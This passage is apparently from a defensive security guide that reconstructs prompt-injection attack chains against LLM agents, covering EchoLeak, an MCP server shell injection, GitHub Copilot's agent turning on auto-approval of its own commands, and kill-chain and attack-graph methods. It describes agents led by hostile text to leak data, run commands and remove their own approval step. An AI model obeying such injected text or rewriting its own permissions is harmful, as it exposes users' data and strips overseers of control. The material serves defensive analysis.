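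These cases fall under a broader rule that Willison quotes from a paper on design patterns for agents: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. To apply the rule, the analyst can add a column to the table for tools that delete or change records, run code or spend money, and treat each as a possible danger in any agent that reads untrusted content.

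### How often agents complete harmful sequences

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would complete a harmful sequence when every call but the last looked acceptable. In one example, an agent compresses an important document, deletes the original because a compressed copy exists, and later deletes all compressed files to free up space, which destroys the only remaining copy.

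The researchers built 483 cases, each with a chain of two to six tool calls, in four complex simulated environments (banking, travel, office work and spam filtering) and 62 simpler ones. They first ran every chain in its environment to confirm that the calls worked. They then used eight models as agents: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families.

Each agent received a conversation in which the earlier calls had already taken place, and the attacker had up to three turns to get the agent to make the last one. On average, the attacks succeeded in 80.0% of cases on the first turn and 91.2% by the third. By the third turn, the success rate was above 90% for seven of the eight models. It was 77.8% for Magistral Small, but that model rarely refused, and the researchers attribute the lower rate to its failures to carry out the task.

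The test covered only the final call, so these figures do not show that the agents went through whole chains on their own. On 390 cases in the four complex environments, the attacks succeeded 95.1% of the time with the earlier history and 72.8% of the time when the attacker made a single request without it. Most of the final calls would therefore have gone through without the history, which points to weak limits on individual calls as well as on sequences.

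Attacks succeeded much less often on real tools. The researchers connected GPT-4.1 to a working file system and web browser, and gave the attacker only the tools' descriptions instead of full knowledge of the environment. In a comparison covering only 32 tasks, 35.5% of attacks succeeded with chains prepared in advance, compared with 12.5% when the attacker improvised.

Li and colleagues also tried several defences, all of which added text to the agent's instructions. The main results for GPT-4.1 were:

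| Added instruction | Attacks that succeeded on the first turn | By the third turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Summarise what the user has been trying to do overall | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms against benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Follow safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms against benefits helped most at first, but most of the gain disappeared once the attacker could try again. ToolShield kept more of its benefit after repeated attempts, although its guidelines came from attacks in the same environments. Two older defensive prompts reduced the final success rate by less than one percentage point. Every defence left the decision to the model. The researchers did not test a confirmation step or a rule in ordinary code, but they name user confirmation as important future work.

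*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) examines attacks that use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for an agent. The researchers made 690 attempts across six models, and in 74.2% of them a chain of hostile skills got the agent to do what the attacker wanted. The success rate with GPT-5.4 was 84.3% when the attack was spread over several skills, but only 17.4% when the researchers merged the workflow into one.

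Both experiments show such chains are feasible, but their success rates depend on favourable conditions. Li and colleagues tested attacks by the user, so their results do not cover instructions hidden in a ticket or web page. They also discarded chains that did not work in the environment, ran each test once, and used GPT-4.1 both to plan the attacks and to judge whether they succeeded. Dong and colleagues assumed that the hostile skills were already available to the agent and that the attacker knew what kind of task the user would set. Merging the skills also changed how information passed between steps, so the gap between 84.3% and 17.4% does not isolate the effect of splitting up the attack.

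Neither study measures how often attackers target deployed systems, because the researchers built every task and ran every attack themselves. Incident records don't measure this either. For the 2026 list, OWASP's project leaders collected 7,714 incident records and found 6,639 detailed enough to sort, according to ReversingLabs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that relatively few recorded incidents involve prompt injection. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, takes the low count as a sign that defences are working. It could also mean that victims don't notice attacks or don't report them. Even with a complete count, calculating a rate would require knowing how many systems are in use and how many of them attackers had targeted.

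## Reconstructing documented incidents link by link

Tracing output and listing tools show an analyst which attacks are possible. After an incident, the analyst also has to work out which steps occurred and how good the evidence is for each. In many well-known cases, researchers demonstrated the flaw before any known attacker used it, so these cases are not strictly incidents. The same method works for incidents and demonstrations, provided the analyst notes which one each case is.

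### Working back from the harm

1. State the harm as something a record can confirm. "A data leak" is too vague, but an investigator can check whether the mail server delivered 400 orders to an outside address at 14:05.
2. Find the component that caused the harm directly, and the record of what it received.
3. Ask what had to be true for that component to act as it did, and which earlier component made it true.
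4. Repeat the question until the answer is text that an attacker could influence.
5. For each link, write down the precondition, the component, the mistaken trust, the evidence and the fix.
6. Remove one link at a time and ask whether the harm would still have occurred.

Starting from the harm keeps the investigation narrow. A mailbox may hold hundreds of suspicious messages, most of which had no effect, but the request that sent the data out has one destination and one time.

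The evidence column should show whether logs from the original event confirm a link or a researcher has only shown it to be possible. A link with neither kind of evidence is an inference.

The last step separates the causes from the circumstances. Suppose the online shop's mail log shows that the support assistant sent 400 customers' orders to an outsider. If the email tool had refused unknown recipients, it would not have sent the orders. If the order lookup had returned only the orders of the customer who opened the ticket, the email would still have gone out, but it would have contained only the attacker's own orders.

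Testing links one at a time can mislead when the data had two ways out. If the same ticket also leaked the orders through an image in the staff console, neither restricting recipients nor blocking images would have prevented the leak on its own. The analyst could then wrongly conclude that neither link mattered, so the analyst should also test removing both together.

### EchoLeak: a leak through permitted addresses

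Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's email, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account. The harm is that private data from Copilot's context reaches an outside server, and the chain behind it looks like this:

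| Link, from the harm backwards | Precondition | Mistaken trust | Evidence | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. A Microsoft Teams service passes the data to an outside server | The chat page requests an address at that service | The page's content security policy permits the service, although it fetches outside addresses on request | Aim Labs' test, and the policy's list of permitted domains | Permit no service that forwards requests |
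| 4. The chat page requests the address | Copilot's reply contains an image | The page treats image addresses in generated text as safe to fetch | Aim Labs' test, and normal browser behaviour | Don't load images from generated text |
| 3. The link filter leaves the address in the reply | The model has written an outside address | The application relies on a filter that recognises only some of the ways to write a link | Aim Labs' tests of several forms | Parse the reply first, then check every address in it |
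| 2. The model puts private data into the address | The outsider's email and the private data are in the same context | The model lets an outsider's text direct what happens to internal data | Copilot's replies in Aim Labs' test | Keep outside email and internal data apart |
| 1. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email | The email is in the mailbox and matches the employee's question | Retrieval accepts outside email as reference material and relies on a classifier to catch attacks | Aim Labs' test; the retrieval engine is not public | Use outside email only when the employee asks for it |

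This attack combined three ordinary features. Retrieval put the attacker's text next to confidential material, rendering turned the model's reply into a network request, and the list of permitted addresses let that request through. There were safeguards in front of the model, the rendering step and the address list, but each covered less than the designers assumed.

Aim Labs developed the final chain in stages, which makes the case unusually good for testing individual links in the chain. The first version produced a hyperlink that the employee had to click. The researchers then used an image, which the browser would fetch automatically, but the content security policy blocked the outside address. They bypassed this through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the employee first had to accept an invitation. Using Teams instead removed that requirement.

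Removing the Teams link would therefore have left the SharePoint version, and removing both would have left the version with a click. Those changes make the attack less likely to succeed but still possible. A complete link filter would have stopped all three versions if it also caught outside addresses passed inside a Microsoft address. Separating outside email from internal data would have stopped them earlier. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, argue that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Copilot may then miss something relevant that a customer or supplier wrote.

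The classifier is a weaker place to stop the chain. If it had caught Aim Labs' email, an attacker could have reworded the message and tried again. Ravia points out that such messages are inherently difficult to detect because they can pass for ordinary instructions to the recipient.

The email also caused Copilot to omit it from the sources it cited. Reddy and Gujral list this as a stage of the attack, but the data would have leaked without it. It still belongs in an investigator's notes because it explains why an employee would see nothing odd and why investigators can't identify the responsible email from the cited sources.

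#### Dates, severity and exploitation

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, work on a fix had begun by April 2025, and Microsoft deployed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software flaws. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications and began stripping some links and images from incoming content. It is less clear which change stopped the attack.

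GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores reflect a flaw that is easy to exploit over a network and seriously exposes confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes a small effect on data integrity and an effect beyond the vulnerable component.

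Both scores assume no user interaction, and Ravia calls the attack "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything in it. Somebody still has to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email, which an employee who uses Copilot every day will probably do eventually.

EchoLeak is an attack chain demonstrated in a widely used product, with no known victims. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

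### GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf: a tool argument reaches the shell

The second, much smaller case involves @akoskm/create-mcp-server-stdio, a package for building MCP servers. It included a tool that tells the model which program is using a given network port. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025) reproduces the advisory of 8 September 2025, which credits the researcher Liran Tal. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54994* (2025) lists the same flaw under its CVE number, which helps when a scanner reports only one of the two identifiers.

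The harm would be an attacker's command running on the computer that hosts the server. The shell would run it from a single line of text that the tool built by inserting the port argument into a fixed command. This is safe only if the argument is nothing more than a port. The argument came from the model, which could have taken it from hostile text in a web page or document.

Anyone can confirm the link between the tool and the shell by reading the vulnerable line of code, but the link between hostile text and the tool is an assumption. The advisory explains that prompt injection could lead a model to supply a harmful argument, but it includes no test in which a model did so.

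The code in the advisory declares the port argument to be a number. If the server enforces that declaration, it will reject text containing a second command before it reaches the shell. An analyst who finds this advisory in a dependency report should check this in a test installation before describing the chain as proven, and should upgrade in the meantime, because upgrading takes little effort.

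Version 0.0.13 fixes the flaw. The advisory recommends using a function that sets the command in advance and passes the arguments separately, along with a marker that stops the program from reading a value as an option. A successful injection could then still make the model call the tool, but the attacker would learn only which program uses a port. If the injection were blocked but the code left unchanged, any other client able to call the tool could still supply a harmful argument. The unsafe command is therefore the link to fix, however well the model resists injection.

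Upgrading the package may not fix every copy of the vulnerable line. Packages whose names start with "create-" often generate a new project from a template, so a developer who generated a server from an older version may have the line in their own code. Searching that code for the function is the only reliable way to find out.

OSV gives the flaw a score of 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. Microsoft gave EchoLeak the same score under CVSS 3.1, but the two versions calculate scores differently, so the match means little. The OSV score also assumes that no user interaction is needed, although the advisory describes the injection as "user initiated". The advisory reports no attacks.

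The advisory correctly classifies the flaw as command injection but omits the model's role. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as an example of attacker-controlled text influencing a tool's arguments and then reaching a command, a path that advisory records often leave out. An analyst has to reconstruct that path from the description and the code.

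### CVE-2025-53773: an agent changes its own permissions

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has an agent mode that can edit files and run commands in a developer's editor. Normally the developer has to approve each command. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the discoverer shows how text in a project could lead the agent to remove that requirement and then run a command of the attacker's choice. Starting from the command, the chain runs backwards as follows:

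1. **The terminal runs the attacker's command.** It does so because the editor no longer asks the developer for approval. The terminal relies entirely on the editor to ask.
2. **The editor stops asking.** A setting in the project folder now tells it to approve tool calls automatically. The editor assumes that a change to this file reflects the developer's wishes.
3. **The agent changes the setting.** It can write to files in the project without approval, and its edits go straight to disk instead of waiting for review. The designers treated editing a file as safer than running a command, which is usually true, but not when the file controls who may run commands.
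4. **The agent accepts the instruction.** It has read hostile text in a source file, a web page, a reported issue or the reply from another tool.

The evidence is a video demonstration in which the agent opens the calculator on the developer's computer. Embrace The Red recorded it on Windows and macOS, and writes that the attack also works on Linux. The researchers Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk appear to have found the flaw independently, and Microsoft told Embrace The Red that it was already tracking the issue. This is good evidence that the flaw exists, but it doesn't establish how often an attack would succeed. A variant with invisible instructions worked several times, though Embrace The Red warns that such instructions are often unreliable and that models commonly refuse them.

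#### Which link to remove

If the editor had ignored the automatic-approval setting when it appeared in a project folder, the demonstration would have failed, but other versions of link 2 would have remained and the harm might still have been possible. Embrace The Red found other files that the agent could change with similar results, including one that defines tasks for the editor to run. The agent could also add a hostile tool server or alter the settings of a second agent working in the same project.

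Removing link 3 closes all of these at once. Embrace The Red recommends that a person approve every file change before it takes effect, as many other editors already require. This depends on the developer reading what they approve, and a one-line change to a settings file is easy to overlook in a long list of edits. Ordinary code could enforce a narrower rule that forbids the agent from writing to any file that controls permissions, commands or tools. This rule is stricter, but somebody has to keep the list of such files complete.

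Removing link 4 would also work if anyone could do it reliably. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, later tested prompt injection in the same editor, The Stack reports. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant model, but Stepankin could still trick it reliably. Stepankin thinks better models may eventually need fewer confirmations, but that for now people have to watch closely what the model does. Newer models resist injection better than Sonnet 4, but if an agent can rewrite its own permissions, one successful injection could let it remove its own restrictions.

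#### The fix and the follow-up

Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 12 August. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the CVE record, gives the flaw a score of 7.8 and lists user action as a requirement, which here means the developer has to use Copilot on a project or page that contains the hostile text. According to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity "Important", listed it as not exploited, and considered exploitation "less likely".

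The record and the discoverer's report name different affected products. MITRE lists only Visual Studio 2022, with the fix in version 17.14.12, whereas Embrace The Red demonstrated the attack in Visual Studio Code, a separate editor. A company that searched its computers only for the product in the record could conclude that its VS Code users were never at risk. Microsoft's advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), changed again on 8 September, so an analyst should also note which version of an advisory they used.

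A researcher using the name Ari_MaccariTA reported bypassing the August fix in a post of 27 November 2025, which is listed by Intruder, a service that tracks discussion of vulnerabilities. The researcher added that Microsoft had recently fixed the bypass as CVE-2025-64660. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives that flaw a score of 8.0 and also lists it as not exploited. The entry's title names VS Code, and its description refers to faulty access control, whereas the August record describes command injection. The newer description is closer to the chain Embrace The Red reported, in which the agent had permission to change something it shouldn't have been able to change.

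### The retailer's shopping assistant

*Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (SecurityInfoWatch, 21 July 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Rein Security had found a chain of vulnerabilities in a major retailer's assistant. Through the public chat interface, an attacker could get past security controls and trigger actions in the retailer's backend systems. The retailer had relied on protection at the gateway, a service that inspects traffic to and from the model. SecurityInfoWatch presents the chain as a possible attack, not one that took place.

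An analyst can use the method to question such an account. The harm is an action in a backend system that the customer had no right to request, so the backend must have accepted the assistant's request without checking whether that customer was entitled to it. This fits a classic confused deputy, and it also suggests why a gateway might not help. A gateway can check whether a message looks hostile, but it may have no record of which orders or accounts belong to the person typing.

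The number of stages in an attack doesn't show how many faults the retailer has to fix. Five stages could be five faults, or two faults and three steps of ordinary use, such as opening a chat and asking about a product. A useful account has to show how each stage made the next one possible. Quarkslab's report on its medical client did this without naming the client, by describing each flaw and rebuilding the chain on a laboratory copy.

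Before relying on the retailer's case, an analyst would want to know which backend action the researchers triggered, whose credentials it used, and whether they repeated the attempt after the retailer's fix. Rein has not disclosed the retailer's name, so outsiders can't use it to look up these details or to match the finding to a CVE record, a severity score or a notice of a fix.

Rein also has a commercial interest in finding that gateways are not enough. Wheatley (2026), in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*, describes its product as software that runs alongside an agent and analyses everything from user prompts to calls to other systems and database access. The finding may well be correct, since permission checks belong close to the action they protect, but the retailer could add such checks to its own backend without buying anything.

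### Comparing the cases

| Case | Source | Sink | Tool | User action needed | Decisive fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outsider's email | The chat page, which fetches an image | Search across the organisation's data | An employee asks Copilot a question that retrieves the email | Remove outside addresses from replies, or keep outside email apart from internal data |
| GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf | Any hostile text the model reads | A shell | Port lookup | Someone uses a model connected to the server | Pass the argument separately from the command |
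| CVE-2025-53773 | A source file, web page, issue or tool reply | The editor's settings, then the terminal | File editing and command execution | A developer uses Copilot on the hostile content | Stop the agent from changing its own permissions |
| Retailer's assistant | The public chat | Backend systems | Backend actions | Probably none, because the attacker uses the chat directly | Probably a check of the customer's rights before each action |

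The fixes in the last column come from the test of removing links and may differ from what each vendor did. None of them relies on the model to recognise an attack. Passing an argument separately repairs faulty code, whereas the Copilot fix removes a power that the agent had by design. The attack did not require the file-editing tool to malfunction, so a reviewer looking only for coding errors would probably have approved the tool.

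Only the retailer's case seems to involve direct injection, so its harm depends on how much more the assistant can do than the customer could do on the website.

### The two ways the halves join

Output handling and tool use can connect in two directions. In the first, generated text becomes a tool argument. In the port lookup, for example, the model writes a value, the application passes it to the tool, and the tool puts it into a command. The error is in the tool, which handles the model's text as trusted input. To confirm this link, an investigator compares the model's reply with the argument in the tool's log. If they match, the text reached the tool unchanged, and either nothing checked it along the way or every check let it through.

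In the second, a tool result becomes new model input. EchoLeak began this way, when a search returned the attacker's email and the application placed it in the model's context. The application may have run the search automatically rather than at the model's request, but the effect was the same. The application mistakenly trusts the result, treating it as background information although an outsider wrote part of it. The investigator compares the tool's result with the text of the next request to the model.

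The joins can follow each other in a loop, and an agent makes this easy:

- The agent reads a file, and the hostile text in it becomes model input.
- The model writes a change to the settings, which becomes an argument to the file-editing tool.
- The tool reports success, and that report becomes model input too.
- The model writes a command, which becomes an argument to the terminal.

The third step in CVE-2025-53773 contains no hostile text, but it gives the model confirmation that the edit worked, so the model can continue. An investigator who collects only the suspicious messages would omit this step, leaving a gap between the edit and the command.

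The two joins also need different fixes. Checking an argument before the tool runs protects the first join, but it would not have addressed the email that Copilot retrieved. Protecting the second join means keeping untrusted results away from sensitive data, which would leave the port lookup unsafe whatever the model had read. In EchoLeak, the second join led to an unsafe display rather than a harmful tool argument, so a defender who watched only tool calls would have seen only a normal search.

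### What a reconstruction cannot establish

The most common gap is the lack of the full prompt. An application may log the employee's question and the final answer, but not the retrieved documents or the unfiltered reply. With EchoLeak, such a log would show a reasonable question and a reply with a broken image. The email would still be in the mailbox, but nothing would connect it to the reply. Missing tool arguments cause a similar problem. If the log records only that the agent edited a file, an investigator can't tell from it that the edit turned off approvals.

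Network records can also look normal. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser contacted a Microsoft Teams address, which is normal traffic in most offices, and the Teams service then contacted the attacker's server. An organisation that logged only domain names would have had no reason to investigate. In ShadowLeak, a similar 2025 chain in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, a hostile email led the agent to search a Gmail inbox and send the data to an outside address. The request came from ChatGPT's own servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the victim's browser and company monitoring might then have no trace of it.

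That leaves the vendor with the best evidence. Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak carries some weight because Microsoft can search records that its customers don't have. But it also has an interest in the answer, and outsiders can't repeat the search. Because records may expire before an incident is investigated, an organisation that uses a hosted assistant can ask in advance how long the vendor keeps the full model input, the list of retrieved documents, the unfiltered reply, tool arguments and outgoing requests from the vendor's servers.

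Public databases don't fill this gap. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation for EchoLeak on 14 June 2025, three days after publication, and for the Copilot flaw on 13 August, one day after publication. CISA's scale has a separate value for flaws with a public proof of concept, but the agency entered "none" for the Copilot flaw even though the record already linked to Embrace The Red's demonstration. Entries made this early are poor evidence of whether the flaws were exploited in the following months.

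Forecasts are easy to misread in the opposite direction. In November 2026, GCVE still showed an estimated 7% chance that someone would exploit EchoLeak within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of listed flaws, even though Microsoft had fixed the service a year and a half earlier. The estimate comes from a statistical model that covers all published flaws, and it is not a report of attacks.

The wording of a report can also make a demonstration look like a criminal attack. In the full title of their study, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, and in the text they describe the injection as "weaponized". Both terms refer to a working attack on a live product. They also note that there was no evidence that criminals had used it, but a reader who sees only the title could easily count EchoLeak among real thefts of data.

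Later accounts of an incident can sound more certain than the original report. Reddy and Gujral include a matrix of which defences would block which steps of EchoLeak. They call it theoretical and say in their limitations section that they ran no experiments, yet they refer to "our tests" when discussing it. The matrix also lists a strict content security policy as a defence that would block the leak. Copilot's page already had a content security policy, and the attack went through an address that the policy allowed, so the claim holds only if "strict" means excluding every service that forwards requests. For a disputed link, an analyst should go back to the discoverer's report and the code, and count later articles as one source if they all rely on the same report.

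## Drawing a chain as stages or as an attack graph

Once an analyst has listed the links of a chain, they can draw them in two common ways. A stage model sorts the events of an attack into a standard order, which lets analysts compare incidents in very different products. An attack graph covers one application and shows all known routes to one harm, including routes that no attacker has taken yet. The graph takes more work, but it shows which fixes would close every route.

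### The promptware kill chain

Security teams often describe an attack as a "kill chain", a series of stages that defenders can interrupt. Brodt and colleagues apply the idea to promptware, their name for prompts that exploit an application's LLM and behave like malware. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of seven stages each one included:

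| Stage | What the attacker does | Cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets a hostile prompt into the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | Gets the model past its safety training or other restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | Has the model find out which data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | Leaves the prompt where the application will read it again | 17 |
| Command and control | Has the application keep fetching new instructions | 2 |
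| Lateral movement | Spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Steals data, moves money, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

An attacker can skip several of these stages, such as reconnaissance if they already know the application. But command and control depends on persistence, because the hostile prompt has to stay in place for the application to keep fetching new orders. Persistence also varies in strength. A hostile email in a mailbox matters only if the assistant retrieves it to answer a question, whereas an instruction saved in the assistant's memory enters every later conversation.

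Counting the entries for each case gives 22 cases with four or more stages. The abstract of the February 2026 version gives "at least twenty-one". The paper also gives a figure of 15, which covers only the cases from 2025 and January 2026. Nine cases reached five stages and none reached six.

The share of cases with at least four stages rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. Brodt and colleagues take this to mean that attacks are evolving into longer campaigns. Products gained memory and tools over those years, which made longer chains possible. But many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, and the review is not a random sample of attacks, so the rise may partly reflect what researchers chose to build and publish.

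### Other ways to divide an attack

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* has five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. It adds a loop, "iterate/pivot", for agents in which one hijack can lead to another. Its worked example resembles the support assistant's display route. An attacker writes a forum post, and the application copies it into its search database. When another user asks a related question, the model puts internal documents into a web address, and the user's browser requests that address.

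The two kill chains define "reconnaissance" differently. NVIDIA uses the term for what the attacker does before planting anything, such as reading documentation and probing the application for errors. Brodt and colleagues use it for a stage after the injection, when the hostile prompt makes the model explore its surroundings. This helps explain why they found it in only one case. Stage counts are therefore comparable only between attacks mapped to the same kill chain.

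MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, separates the two meanings into "Reconnaissance" and "Discovery". Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, or possible attacker aims, such as persistence or exfiltration (getting data out). Techniques are the methods for achieving them. No tactic is specific to output handling, but MITRE's *LLM Response Rendering* covers the display route as a technique.

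Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, describes whole paths instead of stages:

1. A user's prompt leads the model to misuse a tool.
2. Hostile content that the application retrieves leads the model to misuse a tool.
3. One tool prepares the conditions for misusing another.
4. An attacker poisons a searchable index, and a later query brings the poisoned text into a response.
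5. A compromised agent passes hostile prompts to other agents.

The support assistant's tool route fits path 2. It also fits path 3, because the order lookup supplies the contents of the email. The display route doesn't clearly fit any of the five paths, because none of them treats the display as the component that causes the harm. Path 4 ends in a response, but Dehghantanha is mainly concerned there with false or leaked information in the answer itself.

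The models differ most in where they put the moment when the console fetches the attacker's image:

| Model | Divisions | Place for the console's fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Promptware kill chain | 7 stages | Actions on objective |
| NVIDIA's kill chain | 5 stages and a loop | Impact |
| ATLAS | 16 tactics, with techniques | The technique "LLM Response Rendering" |
| Dehghantanha's survey | 5 paths | None; path 4 is the nearest |

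### What a stage model hides

Neither kill chain has a separate stage for insecure output handling. NVIDIA recommends output checks but divides them between the hijack and impact stages. In the promptware model, the support assistant's two routes look identical because both begin with initial access through a ticket and end with the theft of customer data. However, one route needs a fix in the console, while the other needs limits on tools.

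EchoLeak loses even more detail when drawn as stages. Brodt and colleagues give it four, and the last has to cover the link filter, the chat page and the Teams service. Each of these needs a separate fix, so a defender who saw only "data exfiltration" would not know where to start.

Whether an attack includes a stage can also be a matter of judgement. Brodt and colleagues count EchoLeak's email as persistence because it stays in the mailbox. They record no persistence for CamoLeak, a 2025 attack on GitHub Copilot, although its hostile text was in a code repository and presumably stayed there too. If they had counted it, CamoLeak would have had four stages instead of three, even though the attacker's actions were the same.

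An attack with more stages is not necessarily more harmful. Two of the reviewed attacks targeted the coding agent Devin. One had three stages and ended with the attacker's code running on the machine, which Brodt and colleagues put in their most severe class. The other had four stages and exposed a service to the internet.

Brodt and colleagues reply that the kill chain is a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy. This answers the complaint about skipped and merged stages, since an analyst can still use the list to ask whether an attacker could have persisted or spread. The stage counts then deserve less weight, because a rise from three stages to four may come from a change in the attacks or from a borderline labelling decision.

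### AND and OR conditions

An attack graph avoids these problems by recording what each step needs. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), whose system *ATAG* generates such graphs for applications with several agents, distinguish two designs. In a state graph, each node describes the whole system after a step, so the number of nodes grows very quickly. In an attribute graph, each node is a single fact or condition. Five conditions that can each be true or false need five nodes in an attribute graph but up to 32 in a state graph.

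Conditions combine in two ways. Under AND, all of them must hold. Under OR, any one is enough. For the support assistant, the harm is that other customers' data reaches the attacker, and five conditions matter:

- **I (instruction):** the model follows the instruction in the attacker's ticket.
- **T (tickets):** other customers' tickets are in the same request to the model.
- **O (orders):** the order lookup returns other customers' orders.
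- **C (console):** the console fetches outside addresses.
- **E (email):** the email tool sends to any address.

The graph takes the public ticket form for granted, because the shop needs one. The display route requires I AND T AND C, and the tool route requires I AND O AND E. Either route is enough for the harm, so a first attempt at the graph would be:

I AND ((T AND C) OR (O AND E))

This matches the two routes as described so far, but it is incomplete. The model could also put order records into an image address, or email the details it found in other tickets. Data from either place can leave through either exit, so the correct expression is:

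I AND (T OR O) AND (C OR E)

The support assistant therefore has four routes, not two. As a diagram, the graph looks like this:

- Other customers' data reaches the attacker (**AND**)
  - I: the model follows the instruction
  - The model can obtain the data (**OR**)
    - T: from tickets in the same request
    - O: from the order lookup
  - The data can leave (**OR**)
    - C: through the console
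    - E: by email

### Deriving the cut sets

A cut set is a set of links whose removal closes every route. It is minimal if leaving any link out of the set would reopen a route. Removing a condition breaks the link that depends on it, so the analyst can work with the lettered conditions. An AND fails if any of its parts is missing, but an OR fails only if all its alternatives are missing.

The top of the graph is an AND with three parts, which gives three minimal cut sets: {I}, {T, O} and {C, E}. The incomplete version would have given five, and two of those would have left the shop exposed:

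| Conditions removed | Incomplete graph | Correct graph |
|---|---|---|
| C | Open: orders leave by email | Open: tickets and orders leave by email |
| I | Closed | Closed |
| T and O | Closed | Closed |
| C and E | Closed | Closed |
| T and E | Closed | Open: orders leave through the console |
| O and C | Closed | Open: ticket details leave by email |

A shop that fixed one link on each known route could easily choose one of the bad pairs. For instance, limiting the order lookup and blocking images in the console would stop both attacks as described, but the attacker could still have the model email the contents of the open tickets.

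Fixing the console alone closes the display route but not the tool route. Blocking the injected instruction, the cut {I}, would close all four routes. In theory it is the best cut because it is the smallest, but a model may still accept some hostile tickets, so in practice it makes the attack rarer without closing any route.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same distinction after deriving cut sets for a hypothetical attack on large groups of agents. Six conditions each form a cut on their own. Enforcing some of them depends on recognising hostile text or knowing where it came from, which may not be fully possible, but controls outside the model can enforce others. In the shop, ordinary code can enforce both pairs. {T, O} restricts what the model can read, and {C, E} restricts where data can go.

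### When the graph is wrong

A cut set is only as reliable as the graph behind it. If customers could read the notes that the assistant writes on tickets, those notes would be a third exit. {C, E} would no longer close every route, and the shop would have to restrict notes as well. {T, O} would still work, because the model would have no data about other customers to write in a note. Restricting the data protects against exits the analyst forgot, but not against forgotten places where the model can get data.

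*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) analyses a very similar case with an attack tree, a simpler diagram that branches down from the harm. A developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to answer customers of a booking platform. To steal other customers' records, a malicious customer must both manipulate the model and get the data out. The tree shows several ways to do each.

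The researchers then considered a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's commands, with no network access. It blocks one way for data to leave, a command that sends it to a website. The risk rating stays at "very high" because the agent's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and the chat program still fetches images from replies. The rating falls to "moderate" only with both a list of permitted email recipients and a filter for addresses in replies, which together are equivalent to {C, E}. These ratings come from expert judgement, not attempted attacks.

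This tree has no separate objective for access to the data, so it doesn't show the equivalent of {T, O}. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree can be only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues the analyst consults. They add that gaps are easier to find in a tree, because a newly discovered technique has a definite place under an objective.

Automated methods still depend on the analyst. Gandhi and colleagues describe an application as a list of facts, such as which agents exchange data, and write rules for how attacks progress. The program MulVAL combines these facts and rules into a graph. In a trip planner with three agents, it connected a prompt injection in the first agent to a harmful web search by the second and a false itinerary from the third. MulVAL can find combinations that a person might miss, but only if someone has written a rule for each step.

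A badly chosen rule can also make a weak defence look complete. In the *ATAG* examples, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection only if it lacks input sanitisation. Adding a filter would therefore remove the injection and every route that depends on it from the graph, even though real filters miss some attacks. Analysts should instead keep the injection in the graph and record the filter as a partial defence.

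Path length can also be misleading. Dehghantanha proposes counting the steps on the shortest path from untrusted input to a privileged action, where a higher number indicates more barriers. In the support assistant, the path from the ticket form through the model to the email tool has two steps. Limiting the order lookup and handling each ticket in its own request would together prevent the theft, but the count would still be two because it ignores AND conditions.

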